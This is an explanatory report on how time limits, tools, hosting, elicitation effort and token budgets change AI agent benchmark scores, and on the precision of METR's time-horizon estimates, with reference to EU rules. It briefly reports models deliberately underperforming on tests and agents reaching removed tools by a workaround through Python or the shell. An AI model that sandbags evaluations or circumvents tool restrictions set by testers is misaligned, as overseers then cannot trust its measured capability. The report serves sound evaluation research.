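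Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on a repaired version, 2.1. At the standard limits, more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18 percent in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68 percent in Claude Code, although the scaffolds ran different sets of models.

Some of the agents then got up to 32 times the standard time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple scaffold. The longer limit closed most of that gap, and it reduced a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points. Much of the apparent difference in ability between scaffolds was a difference in speed, which testers can easily mistake for ability when they compare scaffolds under a short limit.

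At the longest time limit, the larger models rarely ran out of time but still left some tasks unsolved. The smaller open models solved more tasks as the limit rose, but levelled off at a lower share.

Some limits were too tight even for a correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and 29 percent of those had problems with resources or the environment. Task contributors had based the limits on their own use. The repaired version allows at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the marking program need.

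Task repairs and longer time limits are often introduced together, so their effects are hard to separate. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 82 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under standard conditions, and 92.1 percent with the latest task repairs and a four-hour limit, about four times the usual one. The average relationship that Buchanan and colleagues found between scores on the original and repaired versions would predict about 87 percent from the repairs alone, leaving about 5 points for the extra time. This split is only a rough guess, because one agent in their study scored 7 points above the prediction.

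By August 2026, version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench had an eight-hour limit for every task, and the leading models rarely reached it. Its maintainers had also used Anthropic's method to recalibrate memory and processing power. They now treat any change in an agent's resources as a new version of the benchmark, so testers must run their agents again.

### What happens when a tool disappears

A shell is a tool that lets an agent type commands to the operating system. *MCPWorld* (2025) tested how much a shell helps on about 200 tasks in desktop applications, such as a code editor and a chat program, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent could operate the screen and send commands directly to the applications. It completed 75.1 percent of the tasks with a shell and 65.5 percent without one. The difference was largest on the hard tasks, where the agent completed 23 of 45 with the shell and 13 without it.

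Removing the shell took away several tools at once. The researchers removed a file editor along with it, and the agent's instructions had allowed it to use the shell to install software and download files. Adding the shell to an agent that had only the screen raised its score by less than 4 points, and made almost no difference on easy tasks.

A larger exercise found no significant effect from removing a tool. In 2025, an international network of AI safety institutes and government offices tested two open models, called E and F, on cybersecurity puzzles. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers removed either the shell tool or the tool for running Python programs. But the shell and Python both remained installed on the machine, so the agents ran shell commands from Python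 or started Python from the shell.

These workarounds used many extra tokens. On InterCode, the easier of the two sets of puzzles, removing the Python tool increased token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A missing tool could therefore make an agent fail many more tasks when its token budget is small. The prompts still described the missing tools, and the agents sometimes tried to call them.

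*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) removed tools more thoroughly. In this benchmark, agents write proofs of advanced theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Agents normally have an interactive checker for testing fragments, a build tool that compiles the whole project, and a search engine for Lean's mathematical library. The table shows how many of 72 problems each of two models solved. Each row after the first comes from one run.

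| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
| No interactive checker | 36 | 45 |
| No library search | 35 | 44 |
| No build tool | 24 | 39 |
| No checker or build tool | 1 | 4 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

The agent can use either the checker or the build tool to test whether a proof works, so it can usually manage with one of them. Without either, it can't find and correct its mistakes, and its score falls sharply. Removing tools one at a time, as the institutes did, would not reveal this drop. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6 percent of 230 problems when it had to write each proof in a single reply, with no tools or second attempt. As an agent, it solved 70.9 percent of the same problems.

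Tools can also lower a score. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from two scaffolds and tested two models on science and mathematics. Removing them lowered average accuracy in three of four comparisons with the ZeroClaw scaffold but raised it in three of four with OpenCode. When a Kimi model in OpenCode took the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, tools lowered its pass@1 (the share of attempts that were correct) from 116 of 120 to 104 of 120. They also raised its pass@4 (the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts) from 29 of 30 to all 30.

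Other studies also found that tools don't always help. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents working with images often did about as well with their tools disabled. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that large collections of tools could make web agents use more tokens and take more actions.

Internet access can distort a score in either direction. One InterCode puzzle required a file from the web that the testers could open in an ordinary browser, but the test machine couldn't find the website's address. Both models failed all ten attempts. With open access, an agent may find the benchmark's answers online, which would inflate its score. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, explains that testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. None of these experiments varied only internet access, so its effect on the score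 of an agent that doesn't look up the answers remains unclear.

Faults in the test machines may have lowered other scores in the institutes' exercise. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 percent of Model E's failed InterCode attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. An error message doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure, and a better agent might have worked around it. But some failures were clearly due to faults. One prompt named a file `encrypt.txt` when the real file was `encrypt.py`, and Seah and colleagues found that this mistake caused four of ten attempts at the puzzle to fail.

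### The same model from different hosts

Many testers use open-weight models, which anyone can download, through a company that runs them on its own servers. *Token Arena* (2026) notes that 20 or more companies commonly offer the same popular model, often in several versions that store the model's numbers with different precision.

Epoch AI ran several models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs for each. According to the news site The Decoder, which reproduced Epoch AI's chart, GLM-4.6 scored about 80 percent through the best of 15 hosts and below 40 percent through the worst. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, while others returned empty or incomplete answers, or set a lower limit on answer length than they had advertised.

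Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. It doesn't normally do this for the scores it publishes, so a careful tester would probably find a smaller difference between hosts than this range suggests. Some faults produce no error message, though. The host Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than more established models, which is a problem for anyone who must assess a model soon after its release.

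These were mostly question-answering tests, and agents are more exposed to such faults because they make many requests. If 1 percent of requests fail and the scaffold doesn't retry them, an agent that needs 31 requests will finish without a failure only about 73 percent of the time (0.99³¹). Epoch AI also cites the developer MiniMax's result that its model scored 23 points higher on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench through the company's own interface than through a widely used standard one.

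Even with reliable hosting, scores would still show some variation. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in five software packages on six benchmarks. Changing the package could alter scores significantly even at temperature 0, and the size of the effect depended strongly on the model.

*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reports widespread differences between the developer's own service and those of other companies that host its models. The developer traced many of the odd scores that users had reported to incorrect sampling settings, and released software for checking whether a host runs its models properly.

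Poor hosting could also lead a developer to misapply the EU's voluntary code of practice. The code exempts signatories from its security commitments for a model that is less capable than an openly downloadable one. If a signatory tests the downloadable model through a poor host, that model will appear weaker than it is, and the signatory may wrongly conclude that the exemption doesn't apply.

### Does a better setup reveal ability or add to it?

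When a brief memory spike kills a container, the test has failed to measure the model, and preventing the crash reveals ability the model already had. The gains that Anthropic found above 3x are harder to classify. The agent still had to choose an approach, write the code and interpret the results, and a human programmer doesn't become more skilled by moving to a larger computer. But the agent could do things on the larger machine that it couldn't do on the smaller one, and a score for completed tasks includes that difference.

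Tools raise the same difficulty. Lean's checker finds errors that GPT-5.6 Sol would otherwise miss, but it doesn't write proofs, so it seems reasonable to credit the model with the proofs the model completed. But a tool could also do the whole task. A weak model that passes every position to a chess program will play superb chess, and few people would call that the model's own ability.

Comparing scores with and without a tool isn't enough to determine how much the tool matters, as Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*. They studied an agent that answers questions from databases. One of its tools translated requests into database commands, from which the agent could also learn the names of the database's tables and columns. Removing the tool lowered the agent's success rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro on one set of databases by 6.6 points, which was not statistically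 significant.

The researchers then replaced the translator with a simple lookup that supplied the names but wrote no commands. The agent scored 24.9 points higher with the lookup than with neither tool, and 18.3 points higher with the lookup than with the translator. The translator's small overall gain of 6.6 points therefore combined a 24.9-point gain from the information with an 18.3-point loss from the translation itself. A tester who compared only the translator with no tool might have concluded that the tool hardly mattered.

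Choosing resource limits requires a similar judgement. Anthropic's suggested cap of 3x prevents most crashes, but agents that use less memory still have an advantage. Terminal-Bench 4.0's eight-hour limit removes nearly all the time pressure on leading models. Tight limits measure what an agent can do on a particular machine in a set time, while generous limits come closer to measuring what it can do at all. Both are legitimate, but the same model can score above a cut-off with generous limits and below it with tight ones.

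EU rules only partly settle what test conditions should be. The AI Act's criteria for designation include a model's tools but don't specify which ones a tester should supply. The code of practice ties test conditions to those of customers and relevant malicious users, so results from a large machine count if those people could realistically rent one. A model's measured capability could then rise because memory became cheaper or someone published a better tool, even if its developer never changed it.

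## How much does elicitation effort change a score?

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token budget for its cybersecurity tasks twentyfold, its estimate of the leading models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. On two software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget beyond the largest in common use added less than 2 percentage points to scores. How much extra effort raises a score depends on the task, the model, and whether the agent can detect its own mistakes. Too little effort nearly always makes a score too low, so these errors don't cancel out the way random errors do.

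### Six kinds of effort

Testers can go beyond a model's default settings in several ways.

| Kind of effort | What the tester does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Runs the model as the developer supplies it, in a standard scaffold | Very little |
| Tuning on development tasks | Adjusts the prompt, tools and scaffold on practice tasks | Skilled staff and time |
| Higher reasoning effort | Chooses a setting at which the model reasons for longer | More tokens per step |
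| Larger token budget | Lets each attempt continue for longer | More tokens per attempt |
| Several attempts with selection | Runs the agent repeatedly and keeps the best result | A way to recognise a good result |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further, for example on tool use | Access to the model's parameters or a training service |

Testers usually combine several elicitation methods. Raising the token budget alone may not raise the score, because the budget only sets the point at which the scaffold cuts the agent off, and many agents stop long before that. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the METR researcher joelbkr gives the example of PostTrainBench, where agents have 10 hours to train a small language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after 2 to 4 hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

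Selecting from several attempts helps only if someone or something can identify a good one. A programmer can run a test suite on each version, but a person who needs the answer to a hard science question usually has no answer key. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, whether or not the user could tell which one did.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) says that elicitation is part science and part craft, and that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. AISI's researchers now follow a checklist that requires them to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaks of test data, and report both failed and successful techniques.

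### METR's procedure

METR uses a small development set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and make repairs, then measures the model on a separate test set. When METR tried Claude Code and Codex, for example, it added messages showing the agent how much of its token budget was left. The test set takes about 1,000 runs. METR could in theory finish these in a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks because machines and tasks break and people have to review the results.

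METR's example guidelines (2024) divide failures into three types. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably change. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A "tradeoff" failure comes from a habit that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes on a short task but run out of tokens on a long one.

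Testers may correct spurious failures even on the test set, either by repairing the fault and running the task again or by counting the run as a success. They work on real failures only on the development set and leave any that appear in the final test uncorrected. For tradeoffs, they can either decide beforehand to patch them wherever they occur, or address them on the development set and accept any that remain.

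A tester who tuned the agent on the test tasks would inflate its score. Suppose the tester tries 20 equally good prompts on those tasks, and run-to-run variance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 2.8 points above their true average by luck, and that advantage would disappear on a fresh test.

Testers can inflate the score further by reading an agent's failures and changing its instructions in response. A tester who saw an agent correct only one of Django's two username patterns might add an instruction to look for duplicate code. That could be good advice in general, or it could help with this task and waste tokens on others, and the tester would need new tasks to find out which.

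METR therefore treats a development score far above the test score as a sign of overfitting. It also checks whether the score drops significantly when faulty runs are excluded or repeated. Those corrections should not lower a score, so a significant drop suggests that someone is manipulating the evaluation.

METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. The estimate of a model's capability depends heavily on how testers classify each failure. METR acknowledges in its guide that testers will overestimate a model if they excuse real failures as spurious, and may underestimate it if they overlook failures that someone could easily fix.

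### Scores against token budgets

Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely raised agents' scores much, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study with the security company Irregular, found that newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at its private cybersecurity tasks, and condensed the agents' earlier work to fit the context window. Agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled.

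AISI researchers then tested other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five benchmarks, using one simple scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times, five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five times without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the best one counted.

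The table shows how much the average score rose as the budget increased beyond the largest one that testers commonly use. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Largest common budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
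| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because the budget grew by a factor of only 1.4, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running its code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and gains varied widely between models.

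Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from extra guesses. Resubmission raised the models' success rate by 25.2 points over the first answer when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the lower figure is inflated, because a model got credit for any correct answer it had submitted, including one it later abandoned. Scores with feedback may be realistic for cybersecurity, where an attacker can often see whether a break-in worked, but they are less realistic for questions whose answers are hard to check.

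McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Using ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7 to 60.6 percent, but on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67.3 to 70.1 percent. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and a few did better with one long attempt.

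Time horizons depend heavily on the token budget because longer tasks need more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

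AISI estimated time horizons at an 80 percent success rate on its shorter cybersecurity tasks. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the leading models as a group, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The upward trend in horizons across the year's releases was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

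The figures for the leading models are rough. As of May 2026, the longest task in this set took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. AISI also reported that month that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, so the 2-hour estimate can't apply to every leading model. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The effect may not extend to all software work, since METR saw little change when it quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

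### Reasoning effort on recent models

Developers now sell many models with several levels of reasoning effort, and a tester who leaves the setting at its default may measure a much weaker agent. The Decoder reported July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 on a test of office-style knowledge work. The model's Elo rating was 1720 at maximum effort and 1470 at medium. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the model at maximum effort would win about 81 percent of direct comparisons with itself at medium. The average cost per task was $17.79 at maximum effort and $10.41 at high effort.

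The difference is smaller near the top of the scale. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model scored 97.5 percent at both high and maximum effort on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. On the harder set, ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3 percent at high effort and 90.4 percent at maximum effort, a difference small enough to be chance. ARC Prize had little time before the release, so it tested the model on the newer ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort.

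Maximum effort may not produce the best score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists five effort levels for Claude Fable 5.1, with costs per task that differ by a factor of up to 2.9. The level just below the maximum has the highest score on its general index, 50. But the company's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* puts maximum effort first with 53, so the ranking of the top two levels is uncertain.

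Changing the setup can affect a score far more than the last step in reasoning effort. EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard scaffold and 99.9 percent in another.

### Earlier estimates and forecasts

The first attempts to measure the effect of elicitation used much weaker agents. Researchers compared techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. In 2025, AISI cited gains equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20.

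METR (2024) measured how elicitation effort changed GPT-4's score on 195 moderately easy agent tasks. With a simple scaffold, a version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions solved 5 percent of the tasks, and the June 2023 version solved 30 percent. METR then added better tools and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that an agent is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it competently, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

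The agents in METR's study stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. Two years later, all ten models that AISI tested on its cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. METR's finding was reasonable for GPT-4, but it offers little reassurance about models that can make productive use of a hundred times as many tokens.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tried to predict the effect of elicitation on future models. It made two forecasts in February 2025 for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast used results from Apollo's own simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast used the best published scores. For each, the researchers predicted models' ratings in a public chatbot contest from their release dates, then predicted benchmark scores from those ratings.

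Apollo forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54 percent with low elicitation and 87 percent with high. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the forecasts were 55 and 66 percent. Apollo suggested that the gap was narrower on Cybench because fewer people had tried to optimise agents for it. If so, the gaps partly reflect how much work people had put into optimising agents for each benchmark.

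The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was far too cautious. Apollo had not expected simple scaffolds to reach 90 percent until January 2028, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.0 percent in a minimal scaffold in 2026. Memorised solutions may account for some of that score. Apollo had warned that its method left out the growing use of test-time compute, and some of its researchers already considered the estimates too conservative.

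### Why a weakly elicited score is a lower bound

If an agent completes a task without cheating, the model can do that task in at least one setup. An agent that fails might still succeed with better elicitation, so a weakly elicited score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

A score well above a cut-off is therefore good evidence that a model belongs in the regulated class, even if the testers made little effort. But unless the testers worked hard, a score below the cut-off is weak evidence that the model falls outside the class. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, which could put it above a threshold used to assess risk.

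Scores can still be too high because of leaked solutions, tuning on the test tasks, overly lenient repairs, or picking the luckiest of several runs. Testers can check the records for each of these faults, but the records won't show that a score is too low because nobody tried a better technique. A score may also be too low because the model underperformed on purpose.

The lower bound tends to rise after release, because many more people then look for ways to improve the model's performance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, notes that abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible months later through better prompts or tools. AISI's study with Irregular provides some evidence of this. Its larger budgets and condensed histories also raised the scores of models released before November 2025, though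 by less than they raised the scores of newer models.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability also falls fast, according to Epoch AI, so a small group may later be able to afford a setup that only a wealthy laboratory could afford at launch. If someone steals a model's parameters, or its developer publishes them, outsiders can also fine-tune it. A test just before release can't include methods invented later.

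### When should a tester stop?

If spending more always raises the score, the result may depend more on the tester's budget than on the model. A program with no skill can open any four-digit combination lock within 10,000 attempts by trying every code. METR (2026), in a note on measuring capability, cites a less extreme case. AlphaCode, a programming system, solved almost no problems on the first attempt, but more than 15 percent with 1,000 retries and more than 30 percent with a million.

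The budgets in AISI's tests were far less extreme. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $1,200 for a 12-hour task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. An agent may use more tokens because it is doing a larger job, for which a person would also charge more, or because it needs more tokens for the same job, which is the only one of the two that supports the objection.

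Returns also diminish. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, a tester with twice the money gains only that many points. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, found that scores on the benchmarks it examined levelled off past a certain number of tokens. The objection still applies where scores keep rising, because the tester has to stop before they level off.

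Many testers stop at a plateau, where using more tokens no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues defined weak growth as less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, and AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" that would be large enough to show whether a model has stopped progressing to harder tasks. Stopping at a plateau works well on HealthBench but not on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, where scores had not levelled off at 50 million tokens. A poor scaffold or a tight time limit can also make a capable model's score level off early.

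Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, ten at $5 produce five, and ten at $20 produce six. The cost per success is $20, then $10, then about $33, so the tester would choose $5 per attempt. That is sensible for a company buying an agent's work, but a regulator worried about a dangerous ability might care more about the extra success at $20 per attempt, especially if an attacker would pay $33 per success.

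Another possible limit is what a person would charge for the same task. Joelbkr suggests letting an agent work until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a human would. By this standard, many benchmarks stop agents much too early. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend a few dollars on tasks that would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars. METR's note describes a related measure, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. This measure stops working once the agent does better at every budget.

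The Frontier Model Forum instead recommends that testers match the elicitation effort that the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources, which is close to what the EU's code of practice requires. It also recommends that testers leave a margin for techniques developed later or treat the result as valid only for a limited time. Matching the attackers' effort fits the purpose of a safety test best, but it requires testers to guess how skilled and well-funded the attackers are, and a developer has an incentive to underestimate them.

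METR's 2024 guidelines also limit the staff's effort. Testers keep working on the development set until they have fixed every spurious failure and have dealt with either all the major causes of failure or the five most important ones. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish within a month. The testers then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their score, which makes this one of the few stopping rules that someone can check afterwards. (A separate tool, described in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, decides when further repeats would add little precision, but can't detect weak elicitation.)

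McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against compute, along with the rules for feedback and resubmission. In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown also proposed evaluating models with such curves and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. With a curve, readers can see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a small compute budget. A law with a single cut-off would still have to specify the compute budget at which the score counts.

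## How precise is a time horizon?

An estimate of a leading model's time horizon can easily be too long or too short by a factor of two. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Other reasonable analyses of the same attempts mostly gave shorter horizons, down to about 5 hours. The yearly growth rate of horizons is better established than any single model's horizon.

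### From pass rates to hours

METR can't simply look up the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, because success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length. It fits a smooth curve to the results instead. Barry explained the formula in a March 2026 analysis for METR, and it can be written as:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

- p is the probability that the agent completes a task
- t is the time a human expert needs for that task
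- h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, the fraction t ÷ h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the slope. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an agent with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to what Barry's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve predicts success on 82 percent of one-hour tasks, 66 percent of four-hour tasks and 30 percent of 48-hour tasks. The 80 percent horizon is 12 × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. If β were 1, the curve would be steeper and the 80 percent horizon would be 3 hours, although the 50 percent horizon would still be 12 hours.

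The first of these curves would put the 99 percent horizon at about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR fits the curve separately for each model by finding the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The tasks come in families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

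The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledged that improving on tasks an agent completes about a fifth of the time can shorten its 80 percent horizon. METR suggested that a more flexible curve would be better, but had not used one partly because the 80 percent horizon began as an afterthought and partly because it wanted a method people could easily understand.

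### How METR computes the interval

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples the results at three levels. It first draws task families at random from the 80 or so in the suite, with replacement, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, then attempts within each task. It then recalculates the weights and fits a new curve to get a new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the horizons form the interval.

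The program draws whole families first because an agent that is good at one kind of task tends to pass most of the tasks in that family. If it drew all tasks independently, it would treat 20 similar tasks as 20 separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

Repeated attempts at a task add less information than they seem to, for a similar reason. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83 percent of model-task pairs, the model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. That share would be about 60 percent if attempts succeeded or failed independently at the rates on the fitted curve. Most of the uncertainty in a horizon therefore comes from which tasks the suite contains, and running each task 20 times instead of six would barely reduce it.

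The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is lopsided. Its lower end is 2.3 times shorter than the estimate, and its upper end is 5.5 times longer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the human times for the long tasks were more often guesses. Of 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, the model completed 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence of where the model's success rate would fall.

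METR had tried to prevent this in January by expanding the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This narrowed the intervals for recent models considerably, but within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had come close to the limit of the larger suite.

METR resamples each model separately, so its intervals don't account for task-sampling error cancelling out when comparing models that attempt the same tasks. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap even when there is good evidence that one model is better.

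### The same results, analysed differently

Barry tried to measure several other sources of error that the bootstrap leaves out. The choice of tasks was still the largest source of error, often changing a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. But some other choices mattered nearly as much for Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose horizons were closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. The table shows how its horizons changed. Figures marked "about" are approximate or calculated from percentages Barry reported.

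| Analysis | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 21 min | about 1 h 36 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
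| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise, with a 0.5 percent chance of failing even trivial tasks | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 11 min |

The strangest result is in the second row, where Barry replaced the model's real results on the shortest tasks with perfect ones and its 50 percent horizon fell by a quarter. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9 percent chance on an easy task and the agent fails, that failure reduces the fit about ten times as much as a failure on a task with a 50 percent chance. Failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length, and the suite has no very long tasks to limit this effect. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

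A model's published horizon can therefore get shorter when the model makes fewer careless mistakes on trivial tasks. That is awkward if the number might trigger a legal duty, although Barry found that the change substantially affected only Claude Opus 4.6.

A programming mistake made the problem worse. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program subtracted the square of the slope from the quantity it was maximising. This technique, called regularization, discourages extreme fits, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake reduced the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, and changed those of earlier models less.

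Barry then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some assumed a small chance of failure on easy tasks, some gave all models the same slope, and some assumed no particular shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results for that family. The curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. METR's standard curve did about as well as most of the others, so the data don't give a strong reason to reject it.

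Another test removed the tasks that anyone can read online, about 15 percent of the suite. Most models' 50 percent horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks in which the agent has to improve something as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its attempts on four of these tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent. Memorised solutions could explain the drop, but simple checks found no sign of them, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Barry suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

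Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave a horizon inside METR's interval. This is true, but partly because the interval is so wide. Using private tasks and adjusting for noise are both reasonable changes, and together they lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to the very bottom of the interval.

### Errors in the human times

A time horizon depends on how long people take to complete tasks, which METR knows only roughly. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Barry calculated that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates fall within a factor of 4, so a task estimated at 16 hours could take 4.

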